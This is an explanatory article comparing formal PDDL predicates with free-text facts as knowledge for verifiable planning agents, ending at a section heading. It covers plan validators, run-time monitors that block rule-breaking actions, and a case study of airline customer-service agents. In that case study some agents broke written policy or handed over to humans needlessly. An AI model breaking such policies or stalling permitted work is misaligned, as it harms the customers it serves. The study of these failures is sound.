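# Symbolic predicates and free-text facts as knowledge for verifiable planning agents

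## What predicates, free-text facts and verified plans are

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planning program takes a description of the current situation, the actions an agent can take and a goal, and works out a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field back to about 1966, when researchers wanted to make a wheeled robot act on its own. For most of the time since then, specialists have had to write the knowledge for planning programs by hand in a formal notation. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, can take the same knowledge as ordinary sentences. The designer of a planning agent can now choose between these forms, and the choice matters most when someone wants to check a plan before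 a robot or a booking system carries it out.

A small task shows what the choice involves. A robot with one gripper is in a kitchen with two cups and must carry both to the hall.

### The task in PDDL

The standard notation for such a task is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott released in 1998. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) extended it to time and numbers but kept McDermott's maxim of "physics, not advice", meaning that a PDDL description should cover what is possible in the world and leave the search for a plan to the planner. A description consists of a domain, which holds the general rules, and a problem, which holds one particular situation, so the same domain can serve for two cups or fifty. The example below is a simplified version of Gripper, a standard test case that appears with two grippers in *ActionReasoningBench* (2024).

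```
(define (domain two-cups)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types room cup)
  (:predicates (robot-at ?r - room)
               (cup-at ?c - cup ?r - room)
               (holding ?c - cup)
               (gripper-free))

  (:action pick
    :parameters (?c - cup ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (cup-at ?c ?r) (gripper-free))
    :effect (and (holding ?c)
                 (not (cup-at ?c ?r))
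                 (not (gripper-free))))

  (:action move
    :parameters (?from ?to - room)
    :precondition (robot-at ?from)
    :effect (and (robot-at ?to) (not (robot-at ?from))))

  (:action drop
    :parameters (?c - cup ?r - room)
    :precondition (and (robot-at ?r) (holding ?c))
    :effect (and (cup-at ?c ?r)
                 (gripper-free)
                 (not (holding ?c)))))

(define (problem carry-both)
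  (:domain two-cups)
  (:objects kitchen hall - room  cup1 cup2 - cup)
  (:init (robot-at kitchen) (gripper-free)
         (cup-at cup1 kitchen) (cup-at cup2 kitchen))
  (:goal (and (cup-at cup1 hall) (cup-at cup2 hall))))
```

A predicate is a named property or relation with a fixed number of arguments. For example, `cup-at` relates a cup to a room. Words that begin with a question mark are variables, and replacing them with objects gives a ground atom, such as `(cup-at cup1 hall)`, which is either true or false at any moment. The two-cup task has nine ground atoms: two for the robot's position, four for the cups' positions, two for what the robot is holding and one for whether the gripper is free.

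A state fixes each of the nine as true or false, which makes 2⁹ = 512 possible truth assignments. Most make no sense, such as those that put the robot in both rooms at once, or a cup both in the gripper and on a table. Only 16 can be reached from the starting state. The robot is in one of two rooms, and for each room the cups have eight possible arrangements: four with the gripper empty (each cup in either room) and four with it full (either cup in the gripper, the other in either room). No line of the file forbids the other 496 assignments, but they never arise because no action leads to them from any of the 16. Likewise, the file has no line for the rule that the robot carries one cup at a time. The rule follows from the way `pick` and `drop` switch `gripper-free` off and on, and a short induction proves it.

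`pick`, `move` and `drop` are action schemas. Each has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can act, and effects, which list what the action makes true or false. Anything the effects don't mention stays the same, so `move` doesn't have to mention a cup left behind. One schema stands for many concrete actions. The number is small with two cups and two rooms, but in a freight example from Aiello and Georgievski with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, a single "load" schema covers 45 million actions.

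A plan for the problem is a sequence of concrete actions, and the shortest one here has seven: pick up the first cup, move to the hall, drop it, go back, pick up the second cup, move to the hall, drop it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of such a sequence in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. It is executable if every action's preconditions hold when that action is taken, and valid if the goal also holds at the end. Without the seventh action, the plan is still executable but no longer valid, because picking up the second cup made `cup-at` false for that cup, and only a drop makes it true again.

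A classical planner is a program that searches a description of this kind for a valid plan. "Classical" means that the planner knows the starting state completely, every action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. Even with these simplifications, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Checking a finished plan is easier for a classical task without timing or numbers, because a program can simply simulate the plan's execution. The organizers of the 2002 planning competition relied on this method to judge about 5,000 plans.

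A program called a plan validator checks the plan. In *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) explain that it deserves more trust than the planner because it should be much simpler software, which people can inspect and which is therefore less likely to contain mistakes. Its verdict still depends on the exact rules for updating a state. In the two-cup task, for example, the file allows the robot to "move" from the kitchen to the kitchen, an action that both adds and deletes `(robot-at kitchen)`. The update rule in Aiello and Georgievski's notes adds first and then deletes, which leaves the robot with no location and adds eight dead-end states to the original 16. Abdulaziz and Koller's rule deletes first and then adds, so the robot stays in the kitchen (the count of 16 assumes this rule). To remove such ambiguity, they defined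 the meaning of the notation in the language of a theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, and proved that their validator implements it. VAL, the validator used in most planning competitions, is an ordinary C++ program without such a proof.

### The same task in sentences

Here is the same knowledge in English:

> The robot has one gripper and can carry one cup at a time. It can pick up a cup in the same room if its gripper is empty, and it can put a cup down in whatever room it is in. It can move freely between the kitchen and the hall. The robot and both cups are now in the kitchen. Both cups should end up in the hall.

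The last of these sentences gives the goal. The others are free-text facts, which are statements in ordinary language that an agent stores and a language model interprets. They are shorter than the PDDL and anyone can write them, but they are more ambiguous. If the robot is standing in the hall with the second cup still in its gripper, most people would probably say that the cup is in the hall. Under the PDDL version it is not, and the robot has one more action to perform. Either reading might suit the person who wants the cups, but the PDDL author has chosen one in advance. With the English version, the language model chooses when the question comes up, and it might choose differently next time.

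Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built 50 tasks that exist in both PDDL and English. GPT-5 turned each PDDL file into an English brief, and the researchers checked the briefs against the files by hand. A system under test receives only the English, and its plan is checked against the hidden PDDL. The briefs keep the exact names of objects and actions so that a program can read the plan. Starting from PDDL is convenient because the English only has to match an existing formal version. An agent in a real kitchen would usually start with sentences, and translating them into predicates can introduce errors that are hard to notice.

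How do the sentences reach the agent? A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose an action, carries the action out through some tool or machine, takes in the result and then chooses again. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, put one round of this into a formula:

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ), where mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

The agent draws its action aₜ from a probability distribution π that depends on a fixed instruction I, the latest observation oₜ and mₜ, the part of its memory M that it has retrieved. Free-text facts can therefore be in the instruction, which is in the model's input every time, or in the memory store. A well-known test of customer-service agents puts an airline's rules on bookings and refunds in the instruction, as an English policy document. The memory store may be a running log, a vector store (a database that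 represents each text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together) or a set of tables or graphs.

A fact in the store has no effect until the agent retrieves it. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which memory influences behavior mainly when the agent adds the few memories most similar to its current query to the prompt, the text on which the model acts. Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the query's topic, not whether the memory is true. After the first trip to the hall, "both cups are in the kitchen" is false but still closely matches a query about cups. And if the agent doesn't retrieve the sentence about carrying one cup at a time when the robot is about to reach for a second cup, the rule has no effect on that decision. In a PDDL domain, by contrast, the planner tests the precondition `(gripper-free)` every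 time it considers picking something up.

Predicates differ from free-text facts in that a program with fixed rules works out their consequences, whereas free-text facts need a language model to read the words. Storing sentences in a table or a graph therefore does not turn them into predicates.

### Ontologies and missing facts

The predicate list at the top of the PDDL file gives names and argument types, but little about how cups, rooms and robots relate to other things. An ontology adds this information. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) describes an ontology as a machine-readable account of what kinds of entities there are and how they are related. Ontologies are usually written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL). For the two cups, an ontology might contain a class hierarchy (every cup is a container, every container is a portable object) and axioms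 about `cup-at`. A domain axiom, which is unrelated to a PDDL domain, restricts the relation's first argument, here to cups. A range axiom restricts the second argument, here to rooms. A disjointness axiom states that two classes have no members in common, for example that no cup is a room.

The axioms work in combination. In an example from Orzechowski and colleagues, one axiom makes everything with a birth date a person, and another makes persons and cities disjoint. A database query for the birth date of Dublin, which the data lists as a city, then contradicts the ontology. Without the disjointness axiom, there would be no contradiction, and it would only follow that Dublin is both a person and a city.

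PDDL's types already cover part of this, including simple hierarchies. An OWL ontology adds a logic in which a program called a reasoner can derive new facts and find contradictions. Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, built a small demonstration about engines. A simple classifier turned a sentence such as "battery causes failure of oil engine" into a logical statement, and the reasoner found that the statement conflicted with the ontology. They tried only four sentences, so the demonstration shows how the parts fit together but gives very little evidence of how well they would work in general. An ontology like theirs also does not describe what an action changes, so it can supplement a set of action schemas, but a planner could not plan with it alone.

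Formal notations also need a rule for facts that nobody has written down. The starting state of the two-cup problem lists four atoms, and `(cup-at cup1 hall)` is not one of them, so PDDL treats it as false. Under this closed-world reading, every unstated fact is false, so the author must list everything that is true at the start. OWL uses the open-world reading, in which an unstated fact is unknown, so we could not conclude from the same list that the first cup is not in the hall.

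The difference also affects how axioms are interpreted. Suppose someone adds the atom `(cup-at jug kitchen)` and records nothing about what the jug is. A checker that treats the domain axiom as a closed-world constraint reports an error, because nothing identifies the jug as a cup. An open-world reasoner instead infers that the jug is a cup. Orzechowski and colleagues call this a mismatch and use "contradiction" only for clashes under both readings, such as when the data also lists the jug as a room.

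English has no such rule. Someone who hears that the robot and both cups are in the kitchen will assume that neither cup is in the hall, but is unlikely to assume that the hall has no furniture. A language model also has to infer, case by case, whether something left unstated is false.

### Four meanings of "verifiable"

"Verifiable" can mean at least four things when applied to a planning agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and sorts them partly by whether the check happens before, during or after the agent acts. That distinction is useful, but what the check covers also matters.

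The narrowest meaning of "verified" is plan validation. A validator takes one plan and one formal model and determines whether the plan reaches the goal in that model. The result applies only to that plan and is only as reliable as the model. If the author of the two-cup domain forgets the line `(not (gripper-free))` in the effects of `pick`, the validator will accept a five-action plan in which the robot picks up both cups and makes a single trip, because that plan is valid in the faulty model.

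Trying to prove that the robot never holds two cups in any reachable state would expose that mistake, because the proof fails with the faulty `pick`. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies a related check to agents that use software tools. The agent writes a plan with branches, and before it uses any tool, an automated verifier called Dafny tries to prove that every possible execution of the plan obeys the rules. One rule, from the same airline test, forbids a cancellation unless an earlier check on that reservation has confirmed that none of its flights has been flown. The proof covers every execution of one plan, which is much more than a single run but less than all the states that any plan could reach.

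He and colleagues separate such proofs from run-time checks. Their system also has a monitor that checks each proposed action against the rules and the record of the agent's past actions, and blocks any action that would break a rule. The monitor is needed because the verifier may not prove everything and the language model may stray from the plan. A run-time check concerns only the next step. It could stop a robot that is holding one cup from reaching for a second, but the robot would still need the plan to determine what to do instead. The monitor also compares the result of each action with the result predicted by the formal description, and aborts the run if they differ. This comparison uses evidence from outside the formal description, which a validator simulating a plan in advance does not have.

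Finally, "verifiable" can mean that a person can read what the agent knows and judge whether it is right. In *LLM-Symbolic Systems*, Winikoff recommends that developers consider having a language model generate program code, where the task permits, instead of making decisions live, partly because people can then inspect and test the code. English also does well by this standard, perhaps better than code. An airline manager can read the policy document and spot a wrong rule, but most managers could do little with the corresponding logical formula. However, reading the document shows only what rules the agent has been given, not whether it applies them correctly. In one of the airline cases that Winikoff examined, the policy correctly allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking, but the model misjudged a booking because it looked at the date and ignored the time.

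Developers often have a second language model read and judge the plan, but this does not verify it in any of these senses. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues state that such judges are not verifiers, and He and colleagues make the same point about language models that screen actions at run time, which are easy to set up but offer no formal guarantee.

### Where the two sides part

*LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) compares the two main ways to use a language model for planning from free-text facts. In direct planning, the model reads the facts and writes the plan itself. In formalization, it translates them into a language such as PDDL, and a classical planner finds the plan. The paper favors formalization because language models that plan directly don't guarantee soundness, meaning that a plan they accept as valid may not be valid.

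Almost everyone on both sides accepts that a program can check PDDL and that sentences are easier to write. They disagree about when interpretation should happen and who should be responsible for it. Supporters of predicates want people to fix the meaning of each term before the agent plans, so that a program applies it the same way every time and any mistake can be traced to a specific place in a file. Supporters of free text reply that few experts can build that file (Tantakoun and colleagues themselves call this a major bottleneck), and that checking the file won't reveal facts its author left out. They would rather have the language model interpret each sentence when it is needed, taking the actual situation into account. Much of this disagreement depends on empirical questions: how often language models misread a sentence when they plan from it, and whether they misread it less often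 when they translate it into logic.

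## The case for predicates with fixed meaning

Supporters of predicates begin by noting that anyone who builds a system from components needs to know what each one will do. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue that nobody can guarantee this for a language model. They imagine an agent that books flights to a conference. One time it chooses flights that cover the whole event. The next time it books the return for the morning of the last day because that ticket is on sale. A more careful prompt would have prevented this, but only if the user had anticipated the problem. They consider a bad result in some ways worse than none, because an agent that gets stuck asks its user for help, while a wrong booking may go unnoticed until other agents have acted on it.

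Proponents of fixed-meaning predicates would start from an older kind of agent and let a language model fill in particular parts. These older agents keep explicit records of their beliefs, their goals and the goals they are committed to, so a program can check whether an action serves a goal and when to give a goal up. Proponents want the same precision in messages between agents. Suppose someone hopes to avoid a visitor and has a software assistant ask the host's assistant when the visitor arrives. The host's assistant should answer if it has the time on record, but it should not write to the visitor to find out, because that would reveal who was asking. The English question "Do you know when the visitor arrives?" could be a request for what the assistant already knows or a request to find out. Formal languages for agents have a separate message type for each.

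### Checking the two-cup plan

The two-cup task is small enough to show this kind of guarantee in full. A validator simulates the plan from the starting state, checks each action's preconditions and stops if one is false.

| Step | Action | Preconditions looked up | Atoms true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pick cup1 kitchen` | `robot-at kitchen`, `cup-at cup1 kitchen`, `gripper-free` | `robot-at kitchen`, `holding cup1`, `cup-at cup2 kitchen` |
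| 2 | `move kitchen hall` | `robot-at kitchen` | `robot-at hall`, `holding cup1`, `cup-at cup2 kitchen` |
| 3 | `drop cup1 hall` | `robot-at hall`, `holding cup1` | `robot-at hall`, `gripper-free`, `cup-at cup1 hall`, `cup-at cup2 kitchen` |
| 4 | `move hall kitchen` | `robot-at hall` | `robot-at kitchen`, `gripper-free`, `cup-at cup1 hall`, `cup-at cup2 kitchen` |
| 5 | `pick cup2 kitchen` | `robot-at kitchen`, `cup-at cup2 kitchen`, `gripper-free` | `robot-at kitchen`, `holding cup2`, `cup-at cup1 hall` |
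| 6 | `move kitchen hall` | `robot-at kitchen` | `robot-at hall`, `holding cup2`, `cup-at cup1 hall` |
| 7 | `drop cup2 hall` | `robot-at hall`, `holding cup2` | `robot-at hall`, `gripper-free`, `cup-at cup1 hall`, `cup-at cup2 hall` |

After step 7, the validator looks up the two goal atoms, finds both true and accepts the plan. It has made 15 lookups, 13 for preconditions and two for the goal, and none required a judgment about the cups. A rejection is just as exact. If the plan lacked step 4, the robot would still be in the hall when it reached for the second cup, and the validator would stop there and report that `(robot-at kitchen)` is false.

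### A proof about every reachable state

Fixed meanings also make it possible to prove things about everything the robot could ever do, whatever its plan. The claim here is that exactly one of `(gripper-free)`, `(holding cup1)` and `(holding cup2)` is true in every reachable state. Write g, h₁ and h₂ for these atoms, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The claim becomes

g + h₁ + h₂ = 1

and the proof is an induction on the number of actions the robot has taken. At the start, the problem file lists `(gripper-free)` and neither of the `holding` atoms, so under the closed-world reading the sum is 1 + 0 + 0. Now suppose that the sum is 1 in some reachable state and the robot takes one more action.

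- `move` changes only `robot-at`, so the sum stays the same.
- `pick` requires g = 1, so h₁ and h₂ must both be 0. Its effects set g to 0 and the `holding` atom of one cup to 1.
- `drop` requires one cup's `holding` atom to be 1, so g and the other `holding` atom must be 0. Its effects set that cup's atom to 0 and g to 1.

The sum is 1 again in every case. The domain has no other actions, so the sum stays 1 after any number of steps. With the faulty `pick`, the sum would go from 1 to 2 in the second case, which makes the missing line easy to find.

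The proof uses the same cases for any number of cups, so adding cups doesn't make it longer. With 50 cups and two rooms, the robot can reach 2⁵⁰ × 52 states, more than 58 quadrillion, which is too many to test individually.

In the English version, the conclusion that the robot can carry one cup at a time is just another premise. Nothing in the text connects it to what happens when the robot picks something up. To derive it, we would need a complete list of the actions, an exact account of what each one changes, and a rule that everything else stays the same. The English text does not provide these. For example, it leaves open whether a person could place a second cup in the gripper, and whether a robot that lifts two cups, one standing inside the other, is carrying one cup or two.

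A reader can settle these questions and then do the induction in English, as mathematicians do once they have defined their terms. But settling them requires the reader to fix the meanings of "carry", "empty" and "pick up", which the PDDL author has already done. The proof needs these fixed meanings, but it would also work in another notation that kept them. It does not cover one cup inside another, because the PDDL file cannot describe that case.

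### Outside critics for a language model's plans

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design meant to keep this kind of guarantee while still using a language model. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan, which a set of critics then examines. Hard critics check correctness, and VAL can do this for a PDDL task. Soft critics judge qualities such as style, and can be language models themselves. When critics object, a controller combines their complaints into a new prompt and the model tries again. The feedback can be a bare "no", one error or a full list of errors.

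A plan leaves the loop only when every hard critic has accepted it, so the design is sound if its hard critics are, no matter how bad the language model is. The language model's quality affects whether the loop ever finds a valid plan. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, feedback from VAL raised the success rate to 82% within 15 rounds. In a version of the puzzle with disguised names, the rate reached only about 10% because the language model rarely proposed a plausible plan. Any plan the loop did return was still correct for the formal model that VAL used.

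They argued that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves, citing scores from GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Newer models score far higher, so this part of their argument is dated. The argument about guarantees doesn't depend on those scores. Even if a model gets 999 plans in 1,000 right, someone about to run a plan wants to know whether it is the wrong one. For the two-cup task, a validator can check this with 15 lookups.

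Kambhampati and colleagues also object to systems that use a language model only to translate problems for a solver, because the solver's notation then limits which problems people can pose. They accept that a classical planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle. For other problems, they want the model to guess plans freely and strict critics to check them.

### Cyc and the recorded chain of reasons

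A valid plan may still rest on a false belief, and then someone has to find out which one. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, and the first is explanation. If a user keeps asking "why?", the system should trace its reasoning back to basic premises, each with a known source. Lenat and Marcus take Cyc as their model, a project that had by then spent about four decades writing common-sense knowledge by hand in a formal language.

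They agree that English can express almost anything people want to tell each other. Their objection is that an agent must also draw conclusions from what it hears, and that methods for doing so directly from sentences are very incomplete. One of their examples is the pair "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is identical, but all Swedes share the same king and they don't all share a mother. With y ranging over Swedes, logic keeps the two apart by the order of its quantifiers:

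- ∃x ∀y King(x, y): there is one x who is king to every y.
- ∀y ∃x Mother(x, y): for each y there is some x, possibly a different one, who is y's mother.

People don't notice the ambiguity because they already know about kings and mothers. A planning agent may lack this kind of background knowledge. "Every cup needs a tray" has the same form, and a robot that picks the wrong reading might fetch a single tray for fifty cups.

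In the worked example, a program has to determine whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The premises include the rules that people love their children, that a daughter is one of a person's children, that a significant achievement by someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with the premises, two at a time, until it reaches a contradiction. These steps are the explanation for its conclusion that the person is smiling.

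Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that this does not prove the parent is smiling. Each step is logically valid, but nearly all of Cyc's premises are true only by default, and a long chain of things that are usually true can lead to a false conclusion. The logic is still useful because, if the parent turns out not to be smiling, someone can go through the list and find the premise that failed, perhaps the one about happy people. Lenat and Marcus argue that a language model cannot soundly explain how it reached its answer, which leaves no comparable list to check.

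### The systematicity argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a more general reason to want structured symbols. They argued against connectionism, the view that networks of simple connected units could explain thought without symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that a is on b can also think that b is on a, and that anyone who can infer from "a is on b" that b is under a can draw the matching conclusion when the blocks swap places. They called this systematicity. Symbols with parts explain it easily. The expressions on(a, b) and on(b, a) consist of the same three pieces, and the rule "if on(x, y), then under(y, x)" applies to both because it depends only on their form. In the networks they had in mind, one unit might stand for the whole situation "a is on b" and another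 for "b is on a". Such a network could learn to make the inference from the first unit but not the second. If minds worked like that, some people should be able to make only one of the two inferences, but there don't seem to be any such people. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind uses structured symbols, and that a network which did the same would just be a way of building a symbol system.

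The main reply came from Paul Smolensky, who denied that a network needs a separate unit for each situation. Each object and each role can instead be a vector, meaning a list of numbers spread over many units. The network represents "a is on b" by the sum

a ⊗ top + b ⊗ bottom

where ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. "b is on a" becomes b ⊗ top + a ⊗ bottom. Both sums use the same four ingredients, and a network that can read out whatever fills the "top" role can do so in both cases. Fodor answered in 1990, together with Brian McLaughlin, that a network like this *may* be systematic but doesn't have to be, so its design still fails to explain why minds always are.

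That exchange was about human minds, but its last point also applies to planning agents. The schema `pick` contains a variable, `?c`, so whatever the robot can do with the first cup it can also do with the second. A PDDL author could lose this generality by writing an action for the first cup and none for the second, but anyone who read the file would see that the second action was missing. Only tests can show how far a language model's skill extends.

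Some language models have failed when a task was changed in ways that a symbolic program would handle correctly. When Kambhampati and colleagues disguised the names in Blocksworld, which makes no difference to a classical planner, Claude 3 Opus, now an old model, went from solving 356 of 600 problems to solving none. Winikoff asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to choose a rescue drone's next action from a list of priorities. With a sensible list, the two models gave 11 correct answers out of 12. When the list was reversed, exploring always had top priority, but in one scenario both models sent the drone to deliver food and water. A program that reads priorities from a list would have followed either order. Winikoff's test covered only a handful of cases, though, and the errors don't show that a network can't learn to do the same.

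### Misapplied rules at an airline

Such arguments don't establish whether language models make mistakes often enough in practice to justify the extra work. Winikoff thought that evidence on this was missing and looked for it in the airline domain of τ²-bench, the test of customer-service agents. In each of the domain's 50 tasks, a second language model plays a customer who wants to book, change or cancel a flight or get compensation. The agent has to follow a policy written in English while it reads and edits a database.

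The agent was Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, then the strongest model on this domain with published records. The benchmark's website displayed 50 of its runs, and seven of those had failed. Three of the seven misapplied the written policy:

- Task 1 is the case in which the model checked the 24-hour limit by date alone.
- In task 36, the model changed a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids.
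- In task 37, it failed to cancel a business-class booking that the policy allowed the customer to cancel.

The agent ended two other runs by handing over to a human unnecessarily, and in another it apparently cancelled three flights instead of two. In the last run, task 27, the agent refused compensation, and Winikoff suspected that the agent was right and the benchmark's answer was wrong.

Why would simple formal checks have helped? Task 1 comes down to subtraction. A booking made at 10 a.m. on Monday is 29 hours old at 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and a program that has both times will get this right every time. The main conditions for a cancellation fit in a few lines:

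```
may-cancel(b)  if  now - booked-at(b) <= 24 hours
               or  airline-cancelled(b)
               or  cabin(b) = business
               or  insured(b) and covered(reason)
```

Winikoff would leave the conversation to the language model and run a check like this whenever the model tries to cancel something, either in a separate module or inside the cancellation tool. The database holds most of the inputs but not the customer's reason, so a language model would still have to decide whether what the customer said counts as a covered reason.

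The 50 displayed runs are a small and atypical sample. The model passed 43 of them (86%) but scored 71% over all its runs. The three policy errors in this sample are therefore weak evidence of how common such errors are.

Current models still fail many of these tasks. OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to many different models, ranked GPT-5.1 first on its *τ²-Bench* leaderboard on November 20, 2026, with 80.0% on the airline tasks. Sierra, which makes the benchmark, reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% on its airline, retail and telecom tasks. Scores from different test set-ups are hard to compare because changing the model that plays the customer changes the results.

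Some of the remaining failures are also not the models' fault. In the original version of the airline test, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems with their grading or wording, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, and Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* release corrected wrong answers and ambiguities in the later version. A run can also pass despite breaking the airline policy, because the scoring ignores the rule that agents make only one tool call at a time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that about a third of the agents' turns with tool calls contained several.

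Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built almost exactly what Winikoff recommends. They had a language model turn the airline policy into 16 rules, and a program checked every booking, change or cancellation against those rules and the database before it went through. With a large model, Qwen3-235B, the pass rate rose from 0.39 to 0.54 over 100 runs, and the number of changes that broke a rule fell from 26 to zero. With a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, the pass rate rose only from 0.73 to 0.755, which could easily be chance. That model seldom broke the rules even without the program. Its typical mistake was to choose the wrong flight or payment method for a change that the policy allowed, which eligibility rules cannot catch.

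Formal checks do what their supporters promise, but how much they help depends on the kinds of errors an agent makes. Blocking actions would have stopped the errors in tasks 1 and 36, but not the one in task 37, where the agent should have cancelled a booking and didn't. The first version of the rules that Zhang and colleagues used would have blocked the correct answer to task 37, because it prohibited cancelling any booking with a flown flight, and the plane had left without the passenger. Whoever writes the predicate `flown` must decide whether it describes the plane or the passenger, and a wrong choice will cause the same error in every such case.

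Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on policy passages that a competent person could read in more than one way. One is Task 27, which depends on a rule that provides compensation for a delay "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the booking. Most readers would take this to mean that a customer who does neither gets no compensation, but the benchmark's answer awards it, and none of 12 runs by three models matched that answer. The seven also include Tasks 2 and 32, where Winikoff saw needless handovers, but none of the tasks with the three policy errors, so those still count as errors.

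The same audit contains some of the best evidence for fixed meanings. Cao also found gaps in the retail policy, but they did no harm. For example, one rule allows a tool to be used "once per order" but doesn't specify whether a failed attempt counts. This ambiguity doesn't matter in practice because a successful change moves the order to a new status, and the tools use this exact status field to reject any further change. Cao suggests that the airline's rules are too intertwined for its tools to enforce in this way. This is plausible, but it is a guess based on only two domains. It also points to the main weakness of the case for predicates, which is that the rules that most need a formal version are often the hardest to formalize.

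### The price of fixed meanings

All of these authors accept that somebody has to write the predicates. Cyc shows how much work that can take. Lenat and Marcus put the effort at 2,000 person-years, and larger teams generally got less done in total. In one of their examples, a text mentions leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", and every reader knows that "its" refers to the horse. To give a program that knowledge, the team wrote down that animals have heads, that an animal has only one, that two horses don't share a head, that a horse keeps the same one for life, and so on.

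Cyc was also slow, because its language is far richer than PDDL and more expressive logics take longer to reason in. When the team noticed that their general-purpose theorem prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, they switched it off. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialized reasoning programs. It never caught on widely. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to the project's aims, calls its reception outside the company lukewarm and the system proprietary and complex. Bendiken (2024), in *KNOW*, points out that language models have since picked up much of the common sense that Cyc's developers spent decades writing down. Bendiken still wants a small ontology for people, places and events, with a shared vocabulary that different systems can rely on.

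A planning domain is much smaller than all of common sense. Kambhampati and colleagues expect to need an expert only once per domain. A language model would draft the actions and their preconditions, and the expert would correct and approve them. The correction step is necessary. Zhang and colleagues obtained a set of airline rules from a single request to a model. After some repairs to the rule vocabulary, the rules gave the right verdict in 32 of 33 test cases. When they repeated the request with the unrepaired vocabulary, the new rules blocked 10 of 49 correct actions, mostly because the model had read the basic economy rules more strictly than before. Winikoff lists expertise, time and money among the conditions for using symbolic methods, and adds that some part of the problem must be suited to symbolic representation.

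Not every part of a planning agent needs predicates with fixed meaning. In the design by Kambhampati and colleagues, language models may judge a plan's style or how well it fits a person's preferences, because nobody has a formal test for these. Dignum and Dignum acknowledge that traditional agents are controllable but limited, since people must put in all the knowledge by hand and an agent may lack what a new situation requires. They see the same difficulty with social rules, even though their field has spent decades formalizing them. The simplest way to give an agent a norm is to add a constraint that it can never break, but they think this gets norms wrong. For example, drivers should keep to the speed limit, but people accept that someone will speed when taking a partner who is about to give birth to the hospital.

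## The case for facts in ordinary language

Supporters of free text would leave a planning agent's facts in ordinary language and let a language model supply what the writer took for granted. For example, most people who learn about speed limits also understand the exception for an emergency drive to the hospital, usually without having read it anywhere. *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2023) names five weaknesses of formal knowledge that this approach should fix or at least reduce.

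### Five weaknesses of formal knowledge

Formal knowledge is brittle because a program can't fill in a necessary fact that is missing. Suppose someone has closed the door between the kitchen and the hall. The two-cup file doesn't mention doors, so the planner will return the same seven actions as before and the robot will drive into the door. An agent that stores sentences needs only one more: "The door to the hall is closed." A language model can supply the unstated fact that robots can't drive through closed doors, because its training text contains enough about doors. According to *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), missing "obvious" facts were one reason that expert systems, the rule-based programs that imitated specialists, failed in unusual cases. Projects like Cyc tried to fill the gaps, but generally didn't lead to complete systems that pursue goals in the world.

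Experts also have to write the formal knowledge, as they did for Cyc. Yang and colleagues call this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. A hotel that wants a robot to clear tables probably already has written instructions for its waiters, and an agent that reads English can start with those.

Some knowledge arrives only while the agent is working, and formal systems can't use it in raw form. If a guest calls out "leave the blue one, it's chipped", a classical planner can't use the remark until someone translates it into atoms. The two-cup file has no predicates for blue or chipped, so someone would have to add them first.

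The next weakness is sensitivity to label errors, which matters most when a program learns rules from examples. Suppose a log of a thousand attempts to pick up a cup wrongly records one attempt with a full gripper as a success. A program that looks for a rule consistent with every example then has to reject the correct rule, that the gripper must be empty. Wrong entries also harm planning. If the starting state mistakenly puts the second cup in the hall, the planner returns a three-action plan that leaves the cup in the kitchen.

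Lastly, if one engineer writes `holding` and another writes `carrying` to mean the same thing, a formal system such as a planner treats the symbols as unrelated until someone connects them. Language models can usually handle different wordings because they represent words of similar meaning in similar ways.

These remedies all rely on what the model learned before the task, which is mostly knowledge of what is usual. A model might flag "the second cup is in the bathroom" as a probable mistake, but it might also "correct" that sentence when somebody really did leave the cup there. Yang and colleagues mostly say that language models make the remedies possible, and the experiments they review test logical reasoning over English text, not planning.

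### McDermott's doubts about logic

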